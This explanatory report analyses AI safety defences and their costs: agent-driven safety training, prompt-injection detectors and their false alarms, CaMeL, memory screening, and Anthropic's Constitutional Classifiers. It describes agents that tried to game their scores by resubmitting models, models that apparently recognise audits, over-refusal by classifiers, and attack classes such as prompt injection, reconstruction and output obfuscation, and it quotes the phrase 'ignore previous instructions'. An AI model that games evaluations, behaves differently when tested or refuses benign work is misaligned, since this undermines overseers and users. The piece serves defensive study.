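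The score for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way, even though some of the runs used the same model. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Someone who uses such a model to write a 200-word summary would probably notice that it ignores the limit more often.

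A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In the jailbreak experiment, the researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many benign requests. On one set of tests, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on average, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of benign requests.

The same thing happened in a week-long search on GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, in which agents worked on ten kinds of failure at once. The best acceptable version scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten, but it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers rejected 73 versions, 69 of them for this reason. Fixing one of the ten failures rarely made another much worse, so the main trade-off was between safety in general and helpfulness.

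### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to write down a method, which the researchers then carried out and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

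Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the methods of six human researchers closed 20% on average. The best methods were closer in performance, with the agents' best doing only 20% better than the best human one.

The people also had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could look at their score and try again. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison. The scoring was also harsh on single attempts, because an idea could get zero by failing to improve just one set of tests. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored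 above zero.

Agents that can see their scores may also try to raise them dishonestly. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours improving the score on that same audit, so the 65% is not a held-out result. The researchers did reject any version that showed more signs of recognising the audit. In their searches on open models, a similar check rated only the model's messages in the conversation, so it would miss a model that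 recognised the test but gave no sign of it in those messages. Anthropic reports "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in the released Opus 4.8.

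## Injection detectors and the benign work they block

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a model can use an injection detector, such as one of the four that Nasr and colleagues bypassed with adaptive attacks. A detector scans each *tool output*, the text an agent gets back when it opens an email, searches a calendar or makes a payment, and flags any that seems to contain an injection. Nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, but detectors also flag some of this harmless text and interrupt legitimate work.

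In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues measured this loss of benign work by running GPT-4o on AgentDojo with a detector from the company Protect AI. The detector lowered the attack success rate from around half to about 8%. According to *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026), a later study of defences for agents' memory, the detector also cut benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%. The agent therefore completed about two-fifths fewer tasks when nobody was attacking. Other defences in the same test didn't reduce benign utility. Repeating the user's request after each tool output raised it to 85.5%, presumably because this kept the agent focused on the task.

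Newer models have the same problem. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the detector PIGuard cut the benign utility of DeepSeek-v4-Pro from 89.5% to 54.4%. With no defence at all, static attacks succeeded against this model less than 10% of the time, so a developer using PIGuard would lose 35 percentage points of utility to stop attacks that mostly failed anyway. An adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time with PIGuard in place.

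### How one false alarm ends a task

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo in which a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short message confirming the change. PIGuard scores this message 1.00, the highest possible, although it contains no instruction.

What happens after an alarm depends on how the developer has connected the detector to the agent. In AgentDojo's 2024 test, any alarm aborted the agent, so here it would have changed the password but not paid the bill. Some developers discard the flagged output and let the agent continue. That may do little harm if the output is only a confirmation, but if it is the bill itself, the agent won't have the payee's details. Others pause the task until a person decides whether the flagged output, here a password confirmation, is an attack.

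Long tasks give the detector more chances to go wrong. If it flags each benign output with probability *f*, and an agent reads *n* of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A detector with a 1% false positive rate per output interrupts 9.6% of tasks with ten outputs (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63% of tasks with 100. At a 20% rate, it interrupts 89% of tasks with ten outputs. To interrupt no more than one task in a hundred, a developer needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for tasks with ten outputs and 0.01% for tasks with 100.

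This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent and that every task has the same number of outputs. In Liu's measurements, the 97 AgentDojo tasks produced 339 outputs, or about 3.5 each, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs. The formula predicts a false alarm in about 70% of tasks, but only 59.8% had one. The formula somewhat overstates the share of tasks affected because some tasks have only one or two outputs and several false alarms can fall in the same task.

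### The same detector on different benchmarks

Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, without a language model or an attacker, so that the outputs were certain to be benign. To get injected outputs, Liu planted an attack, replayed the same calls and looked for outputs that had changed. Liu tested fifteen detectors this way on AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. The third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and answers to coding questions, some with planted instructions.

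A detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. On one set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard at its default threshold caught about 73% of injections and flagged 20% of benign outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of benign outputs, it caught 2.1% of injections. At the same 1% false-alarm rate on BIPIA, it caught 95.1%.

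PIGuard is an extreme case, and some of the other detectors did much better. The first two columns of figures in this table use each detector's default threshold, and the last three use the threshold that gives 1% false positives on the relevant benchmark.

| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
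|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (small version) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A developer who chose by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which ranked thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Liu used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agree. For detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. For false positives, τ was 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, so a detector that often interrupts one agent will probably interrupt another.

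A detector's false positive rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of τ-bench's outputs, which are database records. This is partly because tool outputs often come as lists of labelled fields. When Liu removed the labels from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injections as before. But even without the labels, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of injections at a 1% false positive rate.

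PIGuard scores high on BIPIA because its published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA texts. Liu counted only attacks from the half of BIPIA that PIGuard had not trained on. But those attacks came from the same source as the training texts and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the test was only slightly harder than a replay test.

Liu also separated the effect of an attack's wording from that of the text around it. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help when the surrounding text was new. The training data for Horizon-Labs, which led on both agent benchmarks, included structured documents and tool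 outputs with planted instructions. Liu found no text from any of the three benchmarks in the training data that was open to inspection.

All these detection rates are for static attacks, so an adaptive attacker would do better. Liu also chose each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used in the test, which a developer can't do with future traffic. Liu is the study's only author and used Claude to run the experiments and draft the paper, but the code is public and the false positive results are easy to reproduce.

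### Benign text that looks like an attack

Unlike a password confirmation, some benign texts look like injections, such as a security analyst's question about what "ignore previous instructions" means in a log file. NotInject is a set of benign prompts that deliberately include words common in injections. Its creators also trained the PIGuard detector to rely less on such words. Liu's results suggest that this addresses only one cause of false alarms, since the flagged tool outputs contained no instructions.

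In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) note that NotInject may understate the problem, because real requests are more varied than prompts built around trigger words. They therefore added benign prompts about security from public collections. They tested seven detectors, including three they had trained themselves.

Developers often summarise a detector's performance with an *F1 score*, which is 1 for a detector that catches every attack without a false alarm:

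F1 = 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + missed attacks)

One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the benign prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim picked these prompts because they were difficult, so a normal user would see far fewer false alarms. A security team that uses an assistant to discuss attacks might see a rate closer to a third.

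Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for their three detectors, and none gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 with no more than 10% false positives on these prompts. The lowest false positive rates they could reach were between 23% and 28%. The best threshold on validation data also ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across training runs of the same detector, so a developer who retrains a detector can't safely keep the old threshold.

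To reduce false alarms, Shire and Kim also added benign prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. False alarms almost disappeared on test prompts built in a similar way, but stayed far above 10% on prompts from public collections, and adding more examples didn't help. Anthropic saw a similar result when it trained Claude on near-copies of its blackmail test. Training on benign prompts from public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim haven't tried it.

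### When almost every alarm is false

An F1 score also depends on how common attacks are in the test. Test sets often contain similar numbers of attacks and benign texts, but a real agent may read thousands of benign outputs for each injected one.

If an assistant's users generate a million tool outputs and 100 of them contain injections, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only one alarm in 112 is real. On a test set with 1,000 injected and 1,000 benign outputs, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and ten false ones, giving it a respectable F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.018 on the million outputs.

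The result depends heavily on how common attacks are, and the figure of 100 in a million is invented. If 10,000 of the million outputs contained injections, the detector would raise 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. A company whose agent reads email from strangers may be closer to this case than one whose agent reads only internal records.

Having a person review the alarms doesn't solve the problem when attacks are rare. At 30 seconds per alarm, a reviewer would spend 84 hours checking the 10,089 alarms to find 90 attacks. After dismissing a hundred false alarms in a row, the reviewer may well dismiss a real one.

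With 100 attacks in a million, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000, for half the alarms to be real. Liu's tests are too small to show whether any detector is that good. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 benign outputs, but by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for attacks, its true rate could be as high as 0.9%. On τ-bench, its rate was 0.7%. A developer would need about 33,000 benign outputs without a false alarm to be confident of a rate below 0.009%. That is feasible because a company can collect benign outputs from its own agent without inventing any attacks.

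### Work lost to correct alarms

A detector can also keep users' tasks from being completed when it correctly detects an attack. In the tests by He and colleagues, PromptGuard cut the success rate of the attack that imitates chat markers from 46.19% to 0.24% against Qwen3-4B. But the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time under this attack, down from 31.90% with no defence.

The agent lost the work because the detector discards the entire output when it flags an injection. If an assistant fetches ten emails at once and one contains an injection, the assistant gets none of them. Help Net Security likewise points out that discarding a flagged document also discards the data an agent needs from it. False alarms can't explain the loss, because PromptGuard didn't reduce benign utility.

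The comparison with the undefended agent is a little unfair to PromptGuard, because the attack also succeeded in some of the 31.90% of cases where the undefended agent completed the user's task. A user might prefer getting no summary to getting a good one and having a salary file leaked.

This table shows the averages over five static attacks on Qwen3-4B, along with benign utility:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
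|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |

PIGuard's benign utility here is hard to reconcile with the 35-point loss in *AutoDojo*. Discarding an output does less damage than aborting a task, and the detector may have received the outputs in a different format or used a different threshold. Qwen3-4B also fails more than a third of the tasks without a detector, so some false alarms may have occurred on tasks it would have failed anyway. This suggests that developers have to measure how much a detector reduces benign utility with the agent and settings their customers will use.

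Discarding whole outputs also gives attackers an easy way to disrupt a company's assistant. They can send employees an email that reliably sets off the detector, and the assistant then can't read those employees' inboxes. Removing only the suspicious passage would help, but only six of the 41 defences in the survey by Wang and colleagues work on units as small as a passage or a single token.

### Detectors for stored memories

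Attackers can also plant instructions in an agent's memory, as Radware did with ChatGPT, so developers have started to screen memories. Bhowmik measured how much four such defences hinder an agent when nobody is attacking it. The agent read the first 150 turns of each of five long conversations, saved what seemed worth remembering, and answered 255 questions. Bhowmik ran each defence three times.

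Two of the three defences never flagged a turn. One looked for eight kinds of suspicious phrase. The other blocked text that hadn't come from the user, but the test treated every turn as the user's, so it had nothing to block. The third used a language model to check each turn before the agent stored anything from it, and blocked the same three of 750 turns in every run.

The fourth, a *reranker*, caused the most trouble. For each question, the agent retrieved the ten most relevant memories, and a language model then judged whether to trust each one without seeing the question or the conversation the memory came from. It rejected 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. About 20% of questions would have lost a memory if the rejections had been independent, but the reranker often rejected the same memory several times and sometimes rejected more than one for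 the same question.

An annotator reviewed 50 sampled rejections, with Bhowmik deciding the unclear cases, and found nothing in the content to justify 48 of them. In 26 of the 48, the rejected memory was relevant to the question. Yet the reranker had no detectable effect on accuracy, which rose by 0.6 points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8). The agent answered correctly without the reranker and wrongly with it in only three of the 26 cases. The agent can often answer from its other memories, so accuracy alone won't show how much the defence withholds. A test of this size could also have missed a drop in accuracy of one or two points.

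An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but the agent with the reranker answered questions with a different model from the undefended agent. When Bhowmik ran the defended agent's model without any defence, the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. Anyone comparing a product before and after a fix can make the same mistake if the developer also changed the model.

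The four defences combined increased token use by 4.5%. The study included no attacks, so it cannot show whether the defences are worth having.

### Restricting what outside text can trigger

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents injections without trying to detect them. It is one of the "plan-then-execute" designs that Nasr and colleagues did not attack.

AgentDojo includes a task in which the user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. With CaMeL, one model sees only this request and writes a short program that opens the file, finds the account number and the amount, and makes the payment. A second model reads the file and picks out the two values, but has no access to tools. If the file also contains an instruction to email the salary file to a stranger, the agent doesn't send the email, because the program has no step that sends email and no wording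 in the file can add one as long as the program is fixed in advance.

Fixing the plan doesn't by itself stop an attacker from changing the values it uses. If an attacker replaces the account number on the bill, the program will still make a payment, but to the wrong person. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) illustrate this kind of weakness with a hotel listing that contains an instruction to always recommend that hotel. The agent takes no unauthorised action, but the user gets bad advice.

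The same study tested a simpler restriction, in which the agent chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text and can't use others afterwards. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It works well when the user only wants the agent to read something and the attacker wants it to send something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools the user needed were enough for the attacker too. If the agent keeps its context between tasks, an attacker could also use an injection to make it wait for a later task that requires the tool the attack needs.

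In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL cut the average success rate of static attacks from 33.3% to 1.7% on Qwen3-4B, and from 13.5% to 1.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Benign utility changed little. Of the 97 clean tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 56 instead of 60, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 instead of 39. Utility under attack fell by seven points on Qwen3-4B and by five on Llama-3.1-8B. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system, PIPETTE, and may not have got CaMeL's best performance. Both models are also small, and a stronger agent that completes nearly all the tasks could lose more utility.

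### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

The small loss in benign utility is also partly due to the choice of tasks. In most AgentDojo tasks, the user's request already determines what the agent has to do, which suits CaMeL. If a programmer instead asked an agent to install software by following its README file, a model that hadn't read the file couldn't write the plan, because the file contains the steps.

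Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences in their survey can't handle tasks like this, and they rate CaMeL, among others, as suitable only for fixed tasks. That rating may be slightly harsh, because a program can include a choice the planner foresaw, such as paying a bill only if it is below a certain amount. But it can't include commands that appear only in a document the planner isn't allowed to read.

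A defence that is meant to allow tasks that depend on what the agent reads may still block many of them. Progent checks each of the agent's actions against a security policy, and Wang and colleagues rate it as able to handle such tasks. When they tested it on these tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it reduced the success rate of attacks that switch the agent to a different tool to almost zero. But it also refused so many tasks early that its utility without an attack fell below 30%.

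The failures of a restriction like CaMeL are easier for users to work around than those of a detector. A company can tell its employees that the assistant won't follow instructions in documents, so they can do those tasks another way, but nobody can warn them which password confirmation PIGuard will flag. False alarms also add up as the agent reads more pages, while the burden of a restriction doesn't grow with each page.

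Neither serves the programmer with the README file well. A detector would let the agent read the file and act on it only if the file didn't set off an alarm, and PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the README excerpts that Liu collected from GitHub. Stripping out the tables, badges and links reduced this to 5.6%, but an agent that read ten of the stripped excerpts would still have a 44% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent.

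## Two versions of Constitutional Classifiers and their refusal rates

Injection detectors protect users from text planted by others, whereas Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* guard against the few users who want Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A missed injection might expose a company's salary file, but a missed request for weapons help could help someone kill thousands of people, so Anthropic has more reason to accept false alarms. It has published two versions. The second costs far less to run and refuses fewer requests, although the drop in refusals is probably smaller than Anthropic's headline figure.

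### Training a classifier from a written list

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of what users may and may not ask about. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) print the one for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It forbids, for example, help with acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, and allows questions about household chemicals, fireworks and school laboratory procedures.

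The list is too short to train a classifier, so a language model without safety training writes requests in every category, and answers to them. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train the classifiers on the results and on harmless requests supplied by contractors. To respond to a new finding, Anthropic can add a category to the list and generate many variants from it, instead of training on the one reported prompt.

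Including the allowed categories also helps to catch attacks, and it improved robustness by more than 40% in one experiment. A classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions gives such questions high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to let them through, which also lets more attacks through.

The first version used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. In an automated test, about 1.2% of jailbreak attempts still got harmful information out before the cut-off.

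### The prototype and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the model answering all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Some of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the automated grading, such as giving credit for very long answers.

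The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then expanded the list of allowed topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They measured refusals for two revised versions:

| Version | Weapons covered | Refusals on Claude.ai | Attack test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four kinds | About 44% | 183 people, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
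| Revised, broad list | All four kinds | About 1.74% | Replay of a sample of those people's attacks | Fewer successes than against the prototype |
| Revised, narrow list | Chemical only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | About 10,000 prewritten jailbreaks | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |

The narrow version required 23.7% more computation. The paper's abstract reports both thousands of hours of human red-teaming (attacking a system with its developer's permission to find weaknesses) and a 0.38% rise in refusals, but these results come from different versions. The version that withstood the red-teaming refused nearly half of all traffic, and the narrow version, which had the 0.38% rise, had so far faced only static attacks.

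A public challenge in February 2025 came closer to testing a usable version against people. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Given that topic, the classifiers were probably the revised ones with the narrow list. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's jailbreak to be borderline universal.

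The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader quickly told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. However, a real attacker would not be limited to a week.

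The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because one that gets answers to only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The prototype had such gaps, as nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

Sharma and colleagues defend their focus on universal jailbreaks with a simple model. Someone without expertise has to complete every step of a long process, and one failed step ruins it. The researchers assume a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Their best participant got full detail on six questions out of ten, which gives an average chance per step of

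0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

Over ten steps, the attacker's chance of success is about 7% (0.77¹⁰), compared with 60% for someone using an unprotected model (0.95¹⁰). Over 50 steps, the chances are about one in 470,000 and 8% respectively. Partial jailbreaks therefore look much less dangerous in long processes than in short ones. This calculation exaggerates the difference if people can notice a mistake and ask again, which the researchers acknowledge is likely. The argument came up again in June 2026, when Anthropic called the jailbreak behind a US government order against Claude Fable 5 "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

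### Three changes in the second version

Further testing, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), exposed two classes of attack that the first design often missed. In a *reconstruction attack*, the user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them together. In *output obfuscation*, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by giving dangerous chemicals harmless names. Participants in the public challenge had already used substitutions like this.

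Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack of this type and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the answers less.

The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which checks the request and then, as Claude writes the answer, reads it in the context of that request. A classifier that reads only the answer may mistake a disguised answer for cookery, but the request often reveals the disguise. The change increased the compute needed for classification by 50%, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

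A two-stage design reduces the computation needed. A classifier that uses little computation screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. The first stage passed on about 10% of traffic.

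The last change replaced the lightweight classifier with a *linear probe*, which reads Claude's activations instead of its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results, and a high total means the exchange is probably harmful. Because Claude computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger it.

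In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and flags about 5.5% for a separate classifier. The system then decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Out of 10,000 exchanges, about 550 reach the classifier and five are refused. Refusing every exchange the probe flagged would produce about 110 times as many refusals.

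The table compares the researchers' own implementation of the first design with its successors. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets the protected model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Cost of classification (first design = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic |
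|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. If the first design added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude, a system that needs 3.5% of that extra computation adds about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two earlier designs. The probe may be part of the reason, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

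### What 1,700 hours of retesting found

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. One participant found the only high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

These numbers are too small to show by themselves that the final system is more robust than the first design. The two tests found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in total. If both systems were equally weak and each attempt had the same chance of success, a test as small as the second would find at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the second test is even weaker evidence. Participants found four against the first design, but they made 3.5 times as many attempts, and by the same calculation the smaller test would find none of the four about 37% of the time. Attempts by the same person also resemble one another, so the real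 uncertainty is larger.

Other evidence favours the new system. Its attackers had better conditions, with prizes of up to $35,000 and access to the questions and grading guides from earlier rounds. It also reads question and answer together, which should help against disguised answers. The new system is very likely better than the first, but we can't tell from the test how much better.

Results for the two-stage design without a probe depended on who tested it. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. An alternative abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on the accepting conference's website, presents this design as the finished product and reports that no attack on it got answers to all eight questions comparable to an undefended model's. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote to the full paper that experts outside the programme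 found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A similar group might succeed against the final system, which had about a third as many attempts in its bounty test.

### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold for blocking depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_f the cost of a wrongful block and C_m the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)C_f. Allowing the exchange is a mistake only if it is harmful, so its expected cost is *p*C_m. Blocking is better when

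*p*C_m > (1 − *p*)C_f

Adding *p*C_f to both sides gives *p*(C_f + C_m) > C_f, so the developer should block when

*p* > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%.

Suppose that one in 200 people who ask a certain question about storing pesticides is planning an attack, so *p* is 0.5%. At a ratio of 100, the expected loss is 0.5 C_f from allowing the question and 0.995 C_f from blocking it, so the system should answer. At a ratio of 10,000, the expected loss from allowing it rises to 50 C_f, so the system should refuse, although 199 of the 200 people have an innocent reason to ask. This is the reasoning behind a safety margin. Even if the classifier works perfectly, people whose questions fall within the margin are refused because of what a few others might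 do with the same answer.

The rule also explains why two stages work well. A first-stage false alarm only uses the computation needed for a second check. If that is a hundredth as bad as a refusal, then at a ratio of 100 the first-stage threshold falls from 1% to about 0.01%. Similarly, falling back to a weaker model's answer instead of refusing lowers C_f, which justifies blocking more.

False alarms do even less harm in Anthropic's newest layer. After Claude responds, the system prompts the model to assess whether the conversation was harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false positive rate of 1%. A blocking system with that rate would refuse about 20 times as many requests as the final classifiers do. But according to Business Today's *Anthropic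 explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessments only mark conversations for further investigation, so a false alarm takes up some of an investigator's time and the user still gets an answer.

The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to find. Nobody knows the harm from a miss to within a factor of ten, and it varies with what the attacker already knows. One answer rarely gives someone a weapon, but it might if it is the last one they were missing. The rule also requires true probabilities. Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in training data, so a raw score of 1% may mean a real probability far below that.

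Both teams set their thresholds using fixed limits instead of this rule. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on false positives, such as a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Cunningham and colleagues generally set theirs to flag 0.1% of WildChat. A fixed limit is easier to apply and protects users from a developer who overestimates the danger. But it implies some ratio between the harm of a missed jailbreak and the harm of a false positive that nobody has to state or defend, and it stays the same if a more capable model makes each miss more dangerous.

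### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87% between the two versions, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues describe the 0.38% as refusals that the classifiers added to those Claude was already making, while Cunningham and colleagues call it the refusal rate. If Claude already refused 3% of requests, the total with the first version would be 3.38%, and neither 0.38% nor 0.05% would measure how often users get a refusal.

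The measurements also differ in the model, the sample and the kinds of weapon covered. The 0.38% amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using classifiers for chemical weapons only. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but this doesn't show that the classifiers blocked nobody. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with classifiers for all four kinds of weapon. These ran in *shadow deployment*, scoring real requests without affecting the answers.

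The 0.05% is also a share of queries, whereas the 0.38% is based on whole conversations. If refusals were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 0.5% of ten-query conversations, which is more than 0.38%. Refusals probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true share would be lower, but much of the 87% fall could still come from the change of units.

Cunningham and colleagues make a fairer comparison with their own version of the first design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. The fall from that rate to 0.050% is about 32%. They set that version's threshold to flag only 0.1% of WildChat, a much tighter limit than Sharma and colleagues used, which probably explains much of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073%.

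### Refusal rates and false positive rates

Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused. If a share *h* of queries is harmful, and the classifiers catch a share *d* of those and wrongly flag a share *f* of the rest, then

refusal rate = *hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*

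A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million queries. If 400 of them stopped real attempts to get help with weapons, the other 100 blocked honest requests, and the false positive rate is about 0.01%. If none of them stopped a real attempt, it is 0.05%. Since harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate, so Anthropic's description, if anything, overstates how often its classifiers block harmless queries. Someone would have to read the 500 refused queries to find out how many were harmless.

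Some users can face a high refusal rate even when the average is low. Most people never ask Claude anything close to weapons chemistry, so their queries are rarely refused and bring the average down. If scientists in sensitive fields sent 1% of all queries and got all the refusals, an average of 0.05% would mean that the classifiers blocked 5% of their queries.

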